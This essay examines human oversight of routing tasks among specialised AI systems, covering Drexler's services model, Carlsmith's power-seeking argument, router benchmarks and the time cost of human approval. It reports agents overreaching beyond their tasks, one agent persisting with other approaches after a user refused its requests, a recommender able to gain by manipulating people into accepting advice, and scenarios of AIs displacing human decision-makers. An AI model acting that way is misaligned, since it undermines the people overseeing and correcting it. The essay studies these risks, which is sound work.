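# Human oversight of model selection and routing among specialised AI systems

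## Why would a person choose among specialised AI systems?

An organisation can give all its AI work to one general system or divide it among several narrower ones. If it divides the work, something has to decide which system handles each task. Suppose a laboratory has one model that proposes synthesis routes and interprets spectra, another that writes and repairs analysis code, and a third that drafts letters to suppliers and journals. Most choices among them are trivial, such as sending a broken plotting script to the code model. But if simulated yields disagree with measured ones, the cause could lie in the chemistry or in the code, and whoever picks the model has to guess which before anyone has looked.

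A specialised system is an AI system that its developers or owners have built, trained or restricted for a limited range of tasks. The limit can come from the model's training, which covered little else, or from its access, as when a laboratory gives it no browser and no password to the ordering system. A selector decides which AI system handles a task. It can be a person, a fixed rule (such as sending all Python files to the coding model) or another AI.

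The interest in keeping AI systems narrow comes from the problem of alignment. A system is aligned to the extent that it behaves as the people responsible for it intend, including in situations they did not foresee. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) concentrates on one kind of misalignment, in which a system seeks power nobody meant it to have because something is wrong with its objectives. Developers have only loose control over those objectives. They often train by searching for systems that score well on some test, and a system can score well while having learned an objective they did not intend. Carlsmith borrows the example of an AI that learns to leave mazes in which a green arrow marks every exit. It may have learned to find green arrows instead of exits, which developers could discover by testing it in a maze with the arrow in the wrong place. Developers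 can still limit what a system is able to do, even if they cannot be sure what it is aiming at.

### The case for narrow systems, and the case against

Carlsmith treats specialisation as one such limit. He argues that people can more easily predict and correct a less capable system, and that the system has more reason to cooperate because it would struggle to take power or use it. Automating a wide variety of tasks doesn't require one system that can do all of them. An AI skilled at a particular kind of scientific research, but not at hacking, social persuasion, investing or military strategy, seems to him much less dangerous than a general one and comparably useful for curing cancer. He offers no measurements to support this judgement. The claim about usefulness needs them most, because cancer research also involves writing software, recruiting patients and persuading funders.

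Specialisation also has commercial appeal because developers can optimise a narrow system more fully for its one function, much as the best dedicated cameras take better photos than phones.

Carlsmith acknowledges that general systems have advantages over specialised ones. They are more flexible, so a factory that redesigns its product would not need to buy new robots each time. One general system can also be cheaper to create and store than many narrow ones, and easier to coordinate, just as people would rather have one personal assistant than separate ones for email, scheduling, travel and research. Training methods may also favour general systems. Developers first trained GPT-3, an early large language model, to a fairly general level by having it predict text, then tuned it for particular tasks such as coding. This may be the only practical way to train a system for tasks with few examples,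 such as designing a good railway system.

Without these advantages, the narrow arrangement is less competitive. Writers on AI safety use the term "alignment tax" for the speed, quality or money that an organisation loses by using a safer arrangement instead of the most effective one. In the laboratory, this loss would include the minutes the chemist spends moving results from the coding model to the correspondence model, and any information lost in the transfer. A laboratory that finds the loss too great will buy the general system and forgo the safety benefits of the narrow arrangement.

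A specialised system can still be dangerous, depending on what it is good at. Carlsmith points out that a system good only at breaking into computers and copying itself could spread very far, and that one skilled only in science could design a new virus. He adds that a well-coordinated set of specialised systems may act like a single general agent, and that incentives to scale up capabilities will put pressure on any safety method that depends on limiting them.

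### Drexler's services

Before the current generation of AI, *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described a world run on narrow systems in much more detail and called it Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. People discussing very advanced AI had mostly imagined a single agent pursuing its own goals. Eric Drexler started from what developers were already supplying, such as translation, image recognition and search, which he called services. In a 2018 talk of the same name, he described a service as something a system does for someone in bounded time with bounded resources.

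The services are called "comprehensive" mainly because they include the development of new services. When no existing system fits a need, development systems interpret the request, ask for clarification, suggest a design, build and test it, and later monitor and upgrade the product. The product does not rewrite itself, and a translation system, for example, does not need the ability to develop AI. Because it stays fixed between upgrades, its developers can test the same system that people will use. Drexler concludes that the services together would amount to general intelligence, even though none of them needs to be a general agent.

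People direct a collection of specialised AI systems by saying what they want and choosing among the options they are given. In a talk, Drexler used military planning as a deliberately hard case. Commanders state what trade-offs they would accept between the effect on enemy forces, the danger to civilians and the reaction abroad. The planning system returns several good plans within those limits, and the commanders choose one. Drexler expected commanders to insist on making these decisions, since they would not want to give up their power to a system that guesses at their wishes.

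Drexler and Carlsmith have different ideas of narrowness. Drexler's services have narrow jobs but may draw on broad knowledge. A system that translates chemistry books, for example, does better if it has learned chemistry, history and something of human motives. Its job is still only to take in text and put out text, and Drexler expected training for quality and efficiency to discourage any computation that did not serve that job. Carlsmith's safety argument depends on the system lacking dangerous skills in the first place. A correspondence model with a graduate's knowledge of chemistry would count as specialised in Drexler's sense but hardly in Carlsmith's, since anyone who sent it the wrong request could draw on that knowledge.

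Drexler's kind of narrowness has since become the easier one to find. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay written more than four years after the report, points out that Drexler had neglected foundation models, large general models that a company trains once and then adapts to many uses. In the essay's invented example, if every task cost $1 trillion to automate from scratch, companies would begin with the most profitable tasks and work slowly down the list. If a general model cost $999 billion and each adaptation $1 billion, the first task would still cost $1 trillion, but every later one would cost only $1 billion. Specialised versions remain worthwhile because they are cheaper to run. However, they are adapted from a few base models, and a fault in a base model may appear in every version of it. The essay also argues that a small number of base-model developers is easier to control.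 Because different systems may share a base model, a person who consults a second one may not get a very independent opinion.

Early critics doubted that narrow services could compete. *Comments on CAIS* (Ngo, 2019) argues that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can match a unified agent. Ngo also doubted that difficult work splits cleanly. To write his critique, he had to keep revising an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, and he could not see how one service would form that impression and pass it to another that writes essays. In his 2019 *Book Review* of Drexler's report, Scott Alexander worried about tasks with few past examples, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, where people rely on common sense gathered from many fields. Drexler's answer, as Alexander gives it, is that even such broad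 reasoning can be a service and need not take the form of an agent. That may be right, but it means that some services will be broad, and broad services lack part of the protection that Carlsmith hoped for.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, objected on different grounds. He thought the safety of the scheme depends on the order in which services arrive. Dangerous services are likely to come first, he argued, because many of them only need to solve a technical problem, while many services that reduce risk seem to need high-level general reasoning, especially any that would guard against people's own errors of judgement. Dai concluded that a world of services could be quite unsafe and hard to make safe, whereas a general agent, though highly unsafe by default, might become safe with enough research. He opposed pushing for Drexler's model until people understood the strategic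 situation better, and expected the uncertainty to last until very late.

This is a guess about technology that nobody can check far in advance, as Dai acknowledged. It fits Carlsmith's examples, since hacking and virus design are both narrow skills. It also points to a limit on any selector, which can only choose among the systems available. If at some point those include a capable designer of pathogens but no capable checker of its designs, the selector cannot make up for the missing checker by choosing carefully.

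### Where a person can stand

Drexler distinguished three kinds of human involvement in AI research. Participation means acting inside the research process, where a person may slow it down. Guidance means setting objectives and assessing results. Monitoring means watching things like information flows and the capabilities of finished components, so that someone can intervene. He argued that guidance and monitoring need not slow the process down, because both happen outside it.

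A person can oversee the choice of AI systems in similar ways. Under per-task choice, a person selects or approves the system for each task, as the chemist does in the laboratory. Under policy-level oversight, people set the permitted systems and the selection rules, and an automatic selector applies them. The head of the laboratory might rule that questions about toxic compounds go only to the chemistry model, and that this model never gets access to outgoing mail. A person can also review a log afterwards to see which system handled each task, and change the rules where a choice looks wrong. A laboratory can combine all three, with rules for routine requests, a person's approval for a few kinds of request, and a weekly review of the log.

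Drexler's reassurance about delay applies only partly here. He was discussing basic research on algorithms and tools, which need not affect the outside world directly, and he set applications aside because they raise different concerns. The laboratory's models write to real suppliers, so a review on Friday can improve the next week's rules but cannot recall an order placed on Tuesday.

Elsewhere in the report, Drexler discussed real-world decisions and divided them by how quickly they must be made. In missile guidance or financial trading, speed will favor handing control to AI. In strategy, quality matters more than speed, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for people to choose from. By that standard, choosing a model for one plotting script is tactical, while deciding which models the laboratory may use at all is strategic. People would therefore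 do best to keep control of the rules and delegate most individual choices. A few individual choices are also strategic, such as whether to let the chemistry model operate a synthesis robot for the first time.

Ngo expected people to gradually lose even the strategic role. He argued that a firm has no reason to keep a chief executive who can no longer improve on an AI's advice. Drexler thought senior people would keep their authority because they would want to. Both are predictions about incentives, and neither writer had evidence from organisations that had faced the choice.

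Approving what an AI recommends is a milder form of per-task choice, and its value depends on how developers trained the recommender. Let *p* be the probability that a person accepts a piece of advice, and *v* the expected value of the outcome if they do. If rejected advice is worth nothing, the advice has an expected value of *p* × *v*, and a recommender that developers train to maximise this product can increase it by manipulating the person into accepting, which raises *p*. Drexler proposed optimising for *v* alone, so that the recommender gains nothing from manipulation. He warned that competition among AI developers may undo this, because customers may choose the most appealing advice over the most useful.

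Having a person choose a system for each task takes time. If the laboratory makes 300 requests a day and each choice takes 20 seconds, somebody spends 100 minutes a day picking models, and a request that arrives at midnight waits until morning. The person may also choose badly. The chemist may not have noticed that last month's update made the coding model better at spectra, or may keep using whichever model helped last time. A bad choice can have worse results than a poor answer if the task goes to a system with access that the task did not need.

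Software can match tasks to services much faster than a person can, and Drexler expected it to do so. He suggested representing tasks and services as vectors, lists of numbers arranged so that a task lies close to the services that suit it. One search algorithm he cited could find 100 near neighbours among more than ten million vectors within milliseconds. An AI selector would decide which systems act and what work they receive, and Ngo doubted that a service that allocates the others would stay as bounded as they are. If its objectives were faulty, every job in the laboratory could be affected, including those the chemist used to look at before sending them on.

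## How do automatic selectors work, and how well do they choose?

A router is an automatic selector that sends each request to one model from a fixed set. Mathematically, it is a function that takes a request and returns a model. Agrawal and Gupta (2025), in *LLMRank*, define the best choice for a request as the model with the highest value of

*q* − λ × *c*

where *q* is the quality of the model's answer, *c* is its cost, and λ sets how much quality the operator would give up to save money.

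Suppose the laboratory's chemist needs a plotting script repaired. A large general model would succeed 90% of the time and cost 10 cents, while the coding model would succeed 85% of the time and cost 1 cent. If λ is 0, the router ignores cost and picks the large model. If λ is 1 per dollar, the large model scores 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 and the coding model scores 0.85 − 0.01 = 0.84, so the router picks the coding model. Whoever sets λ decides in advance how to trade success against cost for every request.

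The arithmetic is easy once the router has a value of *q* for each model. But the router has to predict *q* before any model has answered, and most of the research is about how to make that prediction.

### An older problem

Computer scientists studied automatic selection long before language models. In *The Algorithm Selection Problem* (1976), John Rice asked how to choose among several algorithms for the same kind of problem when none is best on every case. He proposed measuring features of the case, using them to pick an algorithm, and judging the selection method by how well the chosen algorithms perform. A router does the same, with requests as the cases and models as the algorithms.

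The best-known early success was SATzilla, which Xu, Hutter and colleagues described in 2008. It works on satisfiability problems, where the task is to determine whether some combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. A program that solves one formula in seconds may take hours on another. SATzilla measures simple properties of the formula, predicts how long each available program would take, and runs the one with the shortest predicted time. Versions of it won three gold medals, a silver and a bronze at the 2007 SAT Competition. Running time is easy to measure, and anyone can check a proposed solution by putting the values into the formula. The laboratory lacks this advantage, because the interpretation of a spectrum is harder to check.

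Some selectors are fixed rules. A hospital might own separate algorithms for finding brain haemorrhages, lung nodules and wrist fractures. Its software can send each scan to the right one by reading the image file's header, which records the type of scanner and often the part of the body. This is fast and easy to audit, but it relies on the header being correct. A chest scan labelled "abdomen" goes to the wrong algorithm. The error can be hard to notice, because an algorithm designed to detect one disease may report nothing abnormal in a patient who has another.

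### Deciding before or after an answer

*Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) surveys selectors for language models and sorts them partly by when they decide. Many decide before any model has written an answer. Some crude ones estimate a request's difficulty from its length or its rare words, and send difficult requests to a larger model. Others use a small trained classifier. For example, vLLM Semantic Router sends requests that seem to need step-by-step reasoning to models that can do it, and saves computation by handling the others without it. OpenAI built a router into GPT-5 in 2025.

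A cascade decides whether to use a larger model after a small, cheap one has answered. It estimates how good the answer is and passes the request on if the estimate is too low. The saving depends on how often this happens. If the small model costs 1 cent per request, the large one costs 10 cents, and the cascade passes on 30% of requests, the average cost is 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4 cents. If it passes on more than 90%, it costs more than sending everything straight to the large model. Difficult requests also take longer because they go through two models in turn.

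A cascade has more information than a router that uses only the request, but it depends on its quality check. If a fluent wrong answer passes the check, the request never goes to the larger model. An operator can also use a cascade for safety by checking requests and answers for dangerous content.

### What a router learns from

Some routers are trained on human preferences. RouteLLM, which Moslem and Kelleher discuss, chooses between a strong model and a weak one. Its developers trained it on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two answers and pick the better one, and added comparisons made by a language model. For each request, RouteLLM predicts the probability that people would prefer the strong model's answer, and uses the strong model if that probability is above a threshold. Such votes are plentiful, but people may vote for the most appealing answer rather than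 the best one, a risk Drexler raised about advice.

The other main source is measured performance. Researchers give every model the same requests and score the answers, which produces a table with a row for each request and a column for each model. The table in *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers nine models and about 310,000 requests, which required scoring 2.8 million answers.

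An organisation could avoid this expense by using its own logs, but they contain only the answer from the model that handled each request. If the chemist always sent the hardest spectra to the chemistry model, that model would look worse than it should compared with one that received only easy spectra. Moslem and Kelleher describe one method that corrects for this bias statistically.

The simplest way to use a performance table is nearest-neighbour routing. The router turns the new request into a vector, much as Drexler suggested for matching tasks to services. It then finds, say, the 100 most similar requests in the table and picks the model that did best on them. To add a model, the operator only has to run it on the stored requests and record the scores.

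*Rethinking Predictive Modeling for LLM Routing* (2025) reports that nearest-neighbour routing matches or beats more complicated routers and is more efficient. Across six test sets, two nearest-neighbour routers took less total time than two linear ones. The paper estimates that a single processor core could index ten million past requests in about 47 minutes.

Similar wording can be misleading, however. Two requests may both mention a Python script when one needs a missing bracket added and the other needs a statistical error spotted. *RouteAlign* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate such cases by estimating what each request demands. Its router assigns each request weights on ten capabilities, such as reasoning, software engineering and data analysis, and one of four levels of difficulty. It then looks for evidence of how each model performed on similar demands.

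RouteAlign also excludes any model that lacks a tool the request requires. The laboratory could use the same kind of filter to enforce its own rules, such as the one that keeps the chemistry model away from outgoing mail. The router would then predict quality only for the remaining models.

### How to measure a selector

Researchers compare a selector with two reference points. The single best system is the one that scores highest when it handles every task. The perfect selector is an imagined one that always picks the best available system, and researchers can work out its score once they know how every system did on every task. The share of the gap that a real selector closes is

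(selector − single best) / (perfect selector − single best)

A share of 0% means choosing gained nothing, and 100% means no selector could have done better. A negative share means the organisation would have done better using one system for everything.

In an invented example, three types of task occur in equal numbers. Three specialists each score 90% on their own type and 50% on the other two, while a generalist scores 75% on all three. The generalist is the best single system, because any one specialist would average 63%. A perfect selector sends every task to the right specialist and scores 90%.

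Now suppose a real selector finds the right specialist 90% of the time. It scores 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86%, so it closes (86 − 75) / (90 − 75) = 73% of the gap. More generally, a selector that is right with probability *p* scores 50% + 40% × *p*, which is higher than the generalist's 75% only if *p* is above 62.5%. If the selector is right half the time, it scores 70%, and the organisation would do better with the generalist.

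The 90% limit in this example assumes that the selector knows only the type of each task. Even the right specialist fails on 10% of its tasks, and another system may succeed on some of those. If the four systems failed independently, at least one would succeed on 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 99.4% of tasks. A selector that knew every outcome in advance could reach that score. By that standard, the selector that scored 86% closes only 45% of the gap. Routing benchmarks generally use this harsher standard, so a router can close a small share of the gap even if it rarely mistakes chemistry for coding.

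### How far routers get

*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten routing methods under the same conditions, using 21 datasets and 33 models in total. In one part, routers chose among 20 small open models on 15 datasets. In the other, they chose among 13 flagship models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on ten datasets. The researchers used 70% of the requests for training and the rest for testing, and repeated this with five random splits. Newer models have since replaced many of the flagships, so the scores are more useful for comparing routers than for judging current models.

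The table gives average scores from both parts, together with the results of Agrawal and Gupta, who used data from *RouterBench* (2024), an earlier benchmark with eleven models. The last column applies the formula above to the published scores.

| Test | Single best | Best router | Perfect selector | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, small models | 68.0% | 71.9% | 91.6% | 17% |
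| Li and colleagues, flagship models | 66.0% | 68.6% | 85.7% | 13% |
| Agrawal and Gupta | 81.2% | 84.3% | 94.5% | 23% |

The best routers beat the single best model by only about three or four percentage points. Agrawal and Gupta report that their router achieves 89.2% of the perfect selector's score, compared with 85.9% for GPT-4, the single best model in that test, without any routing.

Li and colleagues also calculated the result of picking the best model for each whole dataset, such as one model for all the questions in a mathematics test. This is close to choosing by task type in the invented example, and would give 73.1% with the small models and 69.2% with the flagships. By that standard, the best routers close 77% and 82% of the gap respectively. They seem to be quite good at recognising what kind of request they have received and which model usually handles that kind well, but they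 are much worse at spotting the exceptions.

The benefit of routing was also uneven in the flagship results. The most accurate router beat GPT-5 on only three of the ten datasets and did slightly worse on the other seven. About 70% of its overall gain came from SWE-Bench, a test of repairing real software, where GPT-5 scored 16.7%, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 35.3%, and the router scored 35.2%. After looking at these scores, a person could have captured much of the gain by writing a rule that sent software repairs to Claude Sonnet 4.

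More complicated routers did not do better. Avengers, the best router for small models, sorts training requests into 64 clusters and sends each new request to the model that did best in the matching cluster. It scored 71.9%, the same as a router with about 14 billion trainable parameters.

The case for routing is stronger on cost. A version of Avengers matched GPT-5's accuracy at 31.7% lower cost, and Agrawal and Gupta's most accurate router cost about a third as much as GPT-4. But saving money can reduce quality. In Li and colleagues' tests, a cascade that tried a cheaper model before GPT-5 cost less than half as much as GPT-5 alone, but scored 59.7% instead of 66.0%.

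The researchers also tested the automatic router of OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models. On the nine datasets where they could run it, the router averaged 49.7% and cost about $82, while GPT-5 alone averaged 65.6% and cost about $107. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the router chose from a different list of models that the researchers couldn't change. But that list included GPT-5, so the low score can't be due to a lack of good models.

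The available figures for RouteAlign come from its developers, most of whom work for the company MemTensor. They report that it beat RouteLLM by 1.4 or 2.2 percentage points, depending on how they averaged the results, at about 1% higher cost. Independent tests would be useful, because Li and colleagues found that several recent routers failed to beat the single best model when tested under the same conditions.

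### Why routers stop short

Lu and colleagues found much the same pattern in a larger comparison of 21 routers on five benchmarks, with nine to 112 models to choose from. On average, the top five methods on each benchmark were only 0.22 percentage points apart. Nearest-neighbour routing was among the top three on every benchmark. Even the best versions were still 10.6 to 29.4 points below the perfect selector.

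Two leading routers could choose different models for up to 70% of requests and still have almost the same accuracy, because each succeeded on about the same number of those requests.

Most of the shortfall came from requests that few models could answer. In a pool of nine models, Lu and colleagues counted a request as hard if at most three answered it correctly. Depending on the benchmark, hard requests made up 9% to 43% of the total but accounted for 53% to 81% of the gap between the routers and the perfect selector. The routers kept sending hard requests to models with strong overall records, although the correct answers were spread more evenly across the pool.

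This is a serious weakness if specialists are kept because each can do something the others can't. A router that learns mainly from averages will tend to overlook a model that is usually mediocre but is the only one that can interpret a rare type of spectrum, so the laboratory would be paying for a model it hardly uses.

Lu and colleagues gave eight routers about 13 times as many training examples, used a larger network to represent the requests, and trained the whole system together. Accuracy rose by an average of only 1.24 percentage points, which left the routers 13.27 points below the perfect selector. A nearest-neighbour router with the same data and larger network, but without the extra training, matched the eight routers' average accuracy.

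Part of the gap could be luck. Language models can give different answers to the same request, so a model may look like the right choice because it guessed correctly once. To check this, Lu and colleagues had nine models answer each of 5,000 requests ten times, and judged each model by the majority of its answers. The perfect selector's score fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, and about 93% of its lead over the best router remained. Most of the gap in that test therefore reflects real differences between models.

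The identity of the best model is less stable. In *From Sampled Outcomes to Capability Distributions*, Lai, Hu and colleagues (2026) took 200 requests from each of three datasets, wrote five versions of each, and had six models answer every version five times. When they compared single answers, the apparent best model changed between samples for 97% of the graduate-level science questions and about two-thirds of the mathematics and reading questions.

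This is compatible with Lu and colleagues' result. If two models are about equally good at a request, the winner may change from one sample to the next even though one of them nearly always succeeds. A router that learns from single answers will therefore learn partly from chance variation. Lai and colleagues propose averaging over repeated answers and subtracting a penalty for models whose quality varies a lot. They report that this generally improved the routers they trained.

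Lu and colleagues suspect that the request alone doesn't contain enough information to choose a model, and that routers may need to see part of a model's attempt first. This would make routers more like cascades and save less time and money, because several models might have to start work on the same request.

### Agents and orchestrators

The selectors described so far pick one model for each request. An orchestrator also splits a task into parts, gives the parts to different systems and combines the results. If the chemist asks why simulated and measured yields disagree, an orchestrator might have the coding model test the simulation and the chemistry model re-examine the spectra. It then has to decide which explanation to accept.

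An orchestrator that assigns each part of a task separately has more chances to choose badly than a router that chooses once. If it assigns each part correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it assigns all the parts of a five-part task correctly only 59% of the time. But unlike the router, it can read the early results and call a different system if one of them looks wrong.

Routing also matters for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, often using tools. On τ²-Bench, a test of conversational agents, Li and colleagues found that no router beat GPT-5 alone, which scored 69.5%, although a perfect selector would have reached 93.6%. Each router chose one model for the whole task. An operator could instead let the router choose at each step, perhaps using a cheap model to search files and a strong one to write a bug fix.

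Choosing a model at each step could save money, but it is harder to learn. Developers may only find out at the end whether the task succeeded, and a failed repair doesn't show which step went to the wrong model. The next model also has to interpret the unfinished work it receives. Zhao and colleagues mention one approach, SkillOrchestra, which uses past runs to estimate how good each agent is at particular skills.

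A poor choice can also waste time, even when the answer is just as good. On τ²-Bench, GLM-4.6 and a version of Qwen3 that reasons at length had similar accuracy and cost, but Li and colleagues estimated that GLM-4.6 took about 32 seconds to respond and Qwen3 about 262. These estimates are based on one provider's speeds, so response times may differ elsewhere. Li and colleagues knew of no router designed to balance accuracy, cost and response time.

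## How much time does a human chooser cost?

A person who chooses a model has to read the request, remember what each model is good at and pick one. The total delay depends mostly on how often the person has to do this.

Suppose the chemist asks an agent why simulated and measured yields disagree. The agent makes 40 model calls of 10 seconds each, one after another, so it finishes in 400 seconds if nobody intervenes. A person needs 30 seconds to choose a model. Alternatively, somebody could spend an hour reviewing the selection rules once every 1,000 tasks and leave the individual choices to a router.

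| How often a person decides | Human time per task | Total time | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 s | 400 s | none |
| Before every call | 1,200 s | 1,600 s | 300% (four times as long) |
| Once per task | 30 s | 430 s | 7.5% |
| One hour per 1,000 tasks | 3.6 s | 403.6 s | 0.9% |

If a person chooses before every call, the task takes

1 + *h* / *m*

times as long, where *h* is the time for each human choice and *m* is the time for each model call. The number of calls cancels out, so a long task slows down by the same factor as a short one. Faster models make the factor larger. If each call took 2 seconds instead of 10, the agent alone would finish in 80 seconds, but with a person choosing every time it would need 1,280 seconds, or 16 times as long.

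The hour of review takes staff time but need not delay tasks, which can keep running under the old rules in the meantime. Choosing before every call takes far more labour. At 20 minutes per task, one person could handle at most 24 tasks in an eight-hour day.

### When the person is busy or away

The table's figures are for a person who is free whenever the agent needs a choice. Suppose ten agents share one person, and each needs a choice before every call. The person takes 300 seconds to make one choice for each agent, so each agent makes one call every five minutes and needs 3 hours and 20 minutes to finish its 400-second task. If each agent needed only one choice per task, the ten together would need 300 seconds of attention in every 430. One person could just about provide that, with little waiting if the tasks start at different times.

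Even more time can be lost when the chooser is away, because a 30-second decision can be delayed eight hours if the request is left overnight. When the choice comes at the start of a task, the chemist can make it before going home, and assigning 20 overnight tasks at 30 seconds each would take ten minutes. This doesn't work if the need for a different model only becomes clear halfway through a task.

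*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) reports that four of the five harnesses it tested, the programs that connect a model to its tools and its user, wait for a person's approval without any time limit. Its design rules forbid a running harness from answering on the person's behalf, which would defeat the purpose of asking. Restarts are harder to handle because a program that is shutting down may cancel an open request, and the agent may then mistake the cancellation for a refusal by the person.

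A waiting agent also ties up computing resources. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, studied production records that included 178,799 sessions from one day. Sessions often sat idle for minutes to hours between steps while still holding files and memory. In one experiment, moving this data to cheaper storage cut memory use by a factor of 4.6. An operator can therefore reduce the resources that waiting ties up, but the user still gets the answer late.

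### How many calls agents make

The invented task has more calls than most real requests. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,265 sessions from 43 developers who used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex in their daily work. On average, a request led to 8.8 model calls and took 4.3 minutes. A 30-second choice before each call would add 264 seconds, roughly doubling the time. The slowdown is smaller than in the invented task because each call, including any tool use, took about 29 seconds instead of 10. One choice per request would add about 12% to the time.

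Individual requests vary widely around these averages. In the median request, the agent made one further call after its first, but in 1% of requests it made 86 or more. Choosing a model before each of those calls would take a person over 40 minutes.

Other sources give somewhat higher counts. Chang and colleagues recorded 64,924 model calls over 4,641 benchmark requests, or about 14 each. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that a typical session had about four turns with around ten agent actions in each, or roughly 40 actions in total, although an action such as editing a file isn't quite the same as a model call. The invented task is therefore closer to a whole working session than to a single request.

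When a person chooses the model for each task, the added time is proportionally small only if the task is long. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, so a 30-second choice would add two-thirds to its length. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026, and the same choice would add about 1% to those. An organisation could reasonably let a router handle short requests and ask a person to choose for long ones.

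### How people answer agents

Good data on how long people take to answer an approval request are scarce. Zhu and colleagues found that people often spend longer reading, thinking and typing between requests than the provider keeps the conversation in its cache. The model then has to process the history again, at about ten times the price of reading it from the cache. But the time between requests includes everything the user does before making a new one, so it is a poor measure of how long one approval takes, and the 30 seconds in the invented example remains an assumption.

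There is more evidence on how often people approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, in which the agent asks to carry out a particular action. Most of those actions are probably harmless, so a high rate is expected. But Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers and showed each of them one clearly dangerous command during a coding session, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic reported these figures while explaining why it had replaced most prompts with an automatic check, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful.

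Academic studies also report fatigue. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. One refused several requests, but the agent kept trying other approaches. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that in 80 of 290 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. Asking them each time could mean hundreds of prompts per session. At 30 seconds each, 200 prompts would take an hour and 40 minutes.

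People can avoid most of this delay by barely reviewing each choice. Someone who spent two seconds approving a model for each of the 40 calls would add only 80 seconds, or 20%, to the task, but would be making few real choices.

People seem to give each request more attention when they are asked less often. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that ask for one decision on a whole plan instead of one at each step. Devin, a coding agent, has one checkpoint for the plan and another for the finished code. Two 30-second decisions would add 15% to the invented task, though properly reviewing a plan or finished code may take much longer.

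Writing rules in advance saves even more time, but it can weaken protection. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) randomly assigned people to different ways of controlling an agent. In the first 94 valid submissions, people who wrote rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach (actions beyond what the task called for) than people who approved each action. Only 16 of the 94 wrote rules, so the size of the difference is uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 to 40 points. Even the people who approved each action let through 40% of the overreach they were asked about.

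### Approving an action and choosing a model

The counts of model calls apply directly to selection, because a selector could switch models at any call. The approval data are less direct evidence, because a person approving a command only has to decide whether one proposed action is acceptable. Selecting a model requires comparing several and predicting which will do best, which may well take longer. The approval data are better evidence that people tire of frequent questions than of how accurately they would choose models.

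In *Learning Agent Routing from Early Experience*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured how selection itself affects inference time, but they used an automatic selector. Their router sends easy questions straight to a language model and difficult ones to a slower agent that can use tools. Compared with always using the agent, the router reduced average inference time by 60.6%.

If the agent took 400 seconds per question, this saving would cut the average to about 158 seconds. A person who made the same choices in 30 seconds each would raise it to about 188 seconds, still less than half the original time. But if the agent took under about 50 seconds, the person's 30 seconds would cancel the whole saving. A laboratory with harder work would probably save less, because the set that Wang and colleagues used to build the router's records had 57 multiple-choice exam questions and only 30 open-ended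 ones.

### Ngo and Shah on people in the loop

In 2019, the AI safety researchers Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah disagreed about whether delays like these would push people out of decisions altogether. Ngo argued in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), his critique of Drexler, that efficiency would create strong pressure to remove people. He expected narrow AIs to merge into one overall system after firms had removed their chief executives, perhaps with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value.

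Shah agreed about tactical decisions that need a quick response, such as those in surgery or combat. He thought the argument was weaker for strategic decisions, partly because people are risk-averse. He compared people's future role to his own use of Google Maps, whose directions he almost always follows but still checks in case they lead to a closed road. He acknowledged that some companies might hand control to an AI and outcompete the others, but he didn't expect a human check to slow a company down much. The AI would do most of the thinking, and the person would only need to check that the result made sense, perhaps with help from other AI services.

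Ngo replied that being in the loop in this sense was irrelevant, since the AI would be acting on its own while a person stood ready to stop it. The AI would have the role that chief executives have today, with people as the board of directors. Shah answered that people have significant control over chief executives, at least compared with the control they might have over a superintelligent AI pursuing a long-term goal.

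The arithmetic supports both of them, for different decisions. Few organisations would accept a fourfold delay to choose every model call by hand, so the pressure Ngo describes is real for that decision. Choosing once per task, or occasionally reviewing the rules, takes so little time that efficiency alone is a weak reason to stop.

However, Shah's argument depends on checks being quick. Anthropic found that Claude writes an average of 2,400 words per turn. Reading them at 240 words a minute would take ten minutes, longer than the whole 400-second task. A 30-second check can catch the equivalent of a closed road but leaves most of the AI's reasoning unexamined, which is close to what Ngo meant by a finger over the stop button.

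The way people use Claude Code fits Shah's distinction fairly well. Anthropic used an AI classifier on transcripts to estimate that users make about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. However, planning a piece of software is much less strategic than running a company.

People also give up more of the small decisions as they gain experience. In Anthropic's autonomy data, newer users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to around 9%, so experienced users still seem to monitor the work. Users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that they also have some influence before the work begins.

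Ngo's prediction about chief executives applied only if the AI's advice was so good that a person could no longer improve on it. Coding had not reached that point in the sessions Anthropic studied, which ended in April 2026. Among similar sessions, 15% succeeded when the user seemed to be a novice at the task, compared with 28% to 33% when the user seemed to have intermediate skill or better. These figures count only successes with firm evidence, such as passing tests. The comparison can't prove that expertise caused the difference, but it suggests that a knowledgeable person's time still improved the result.

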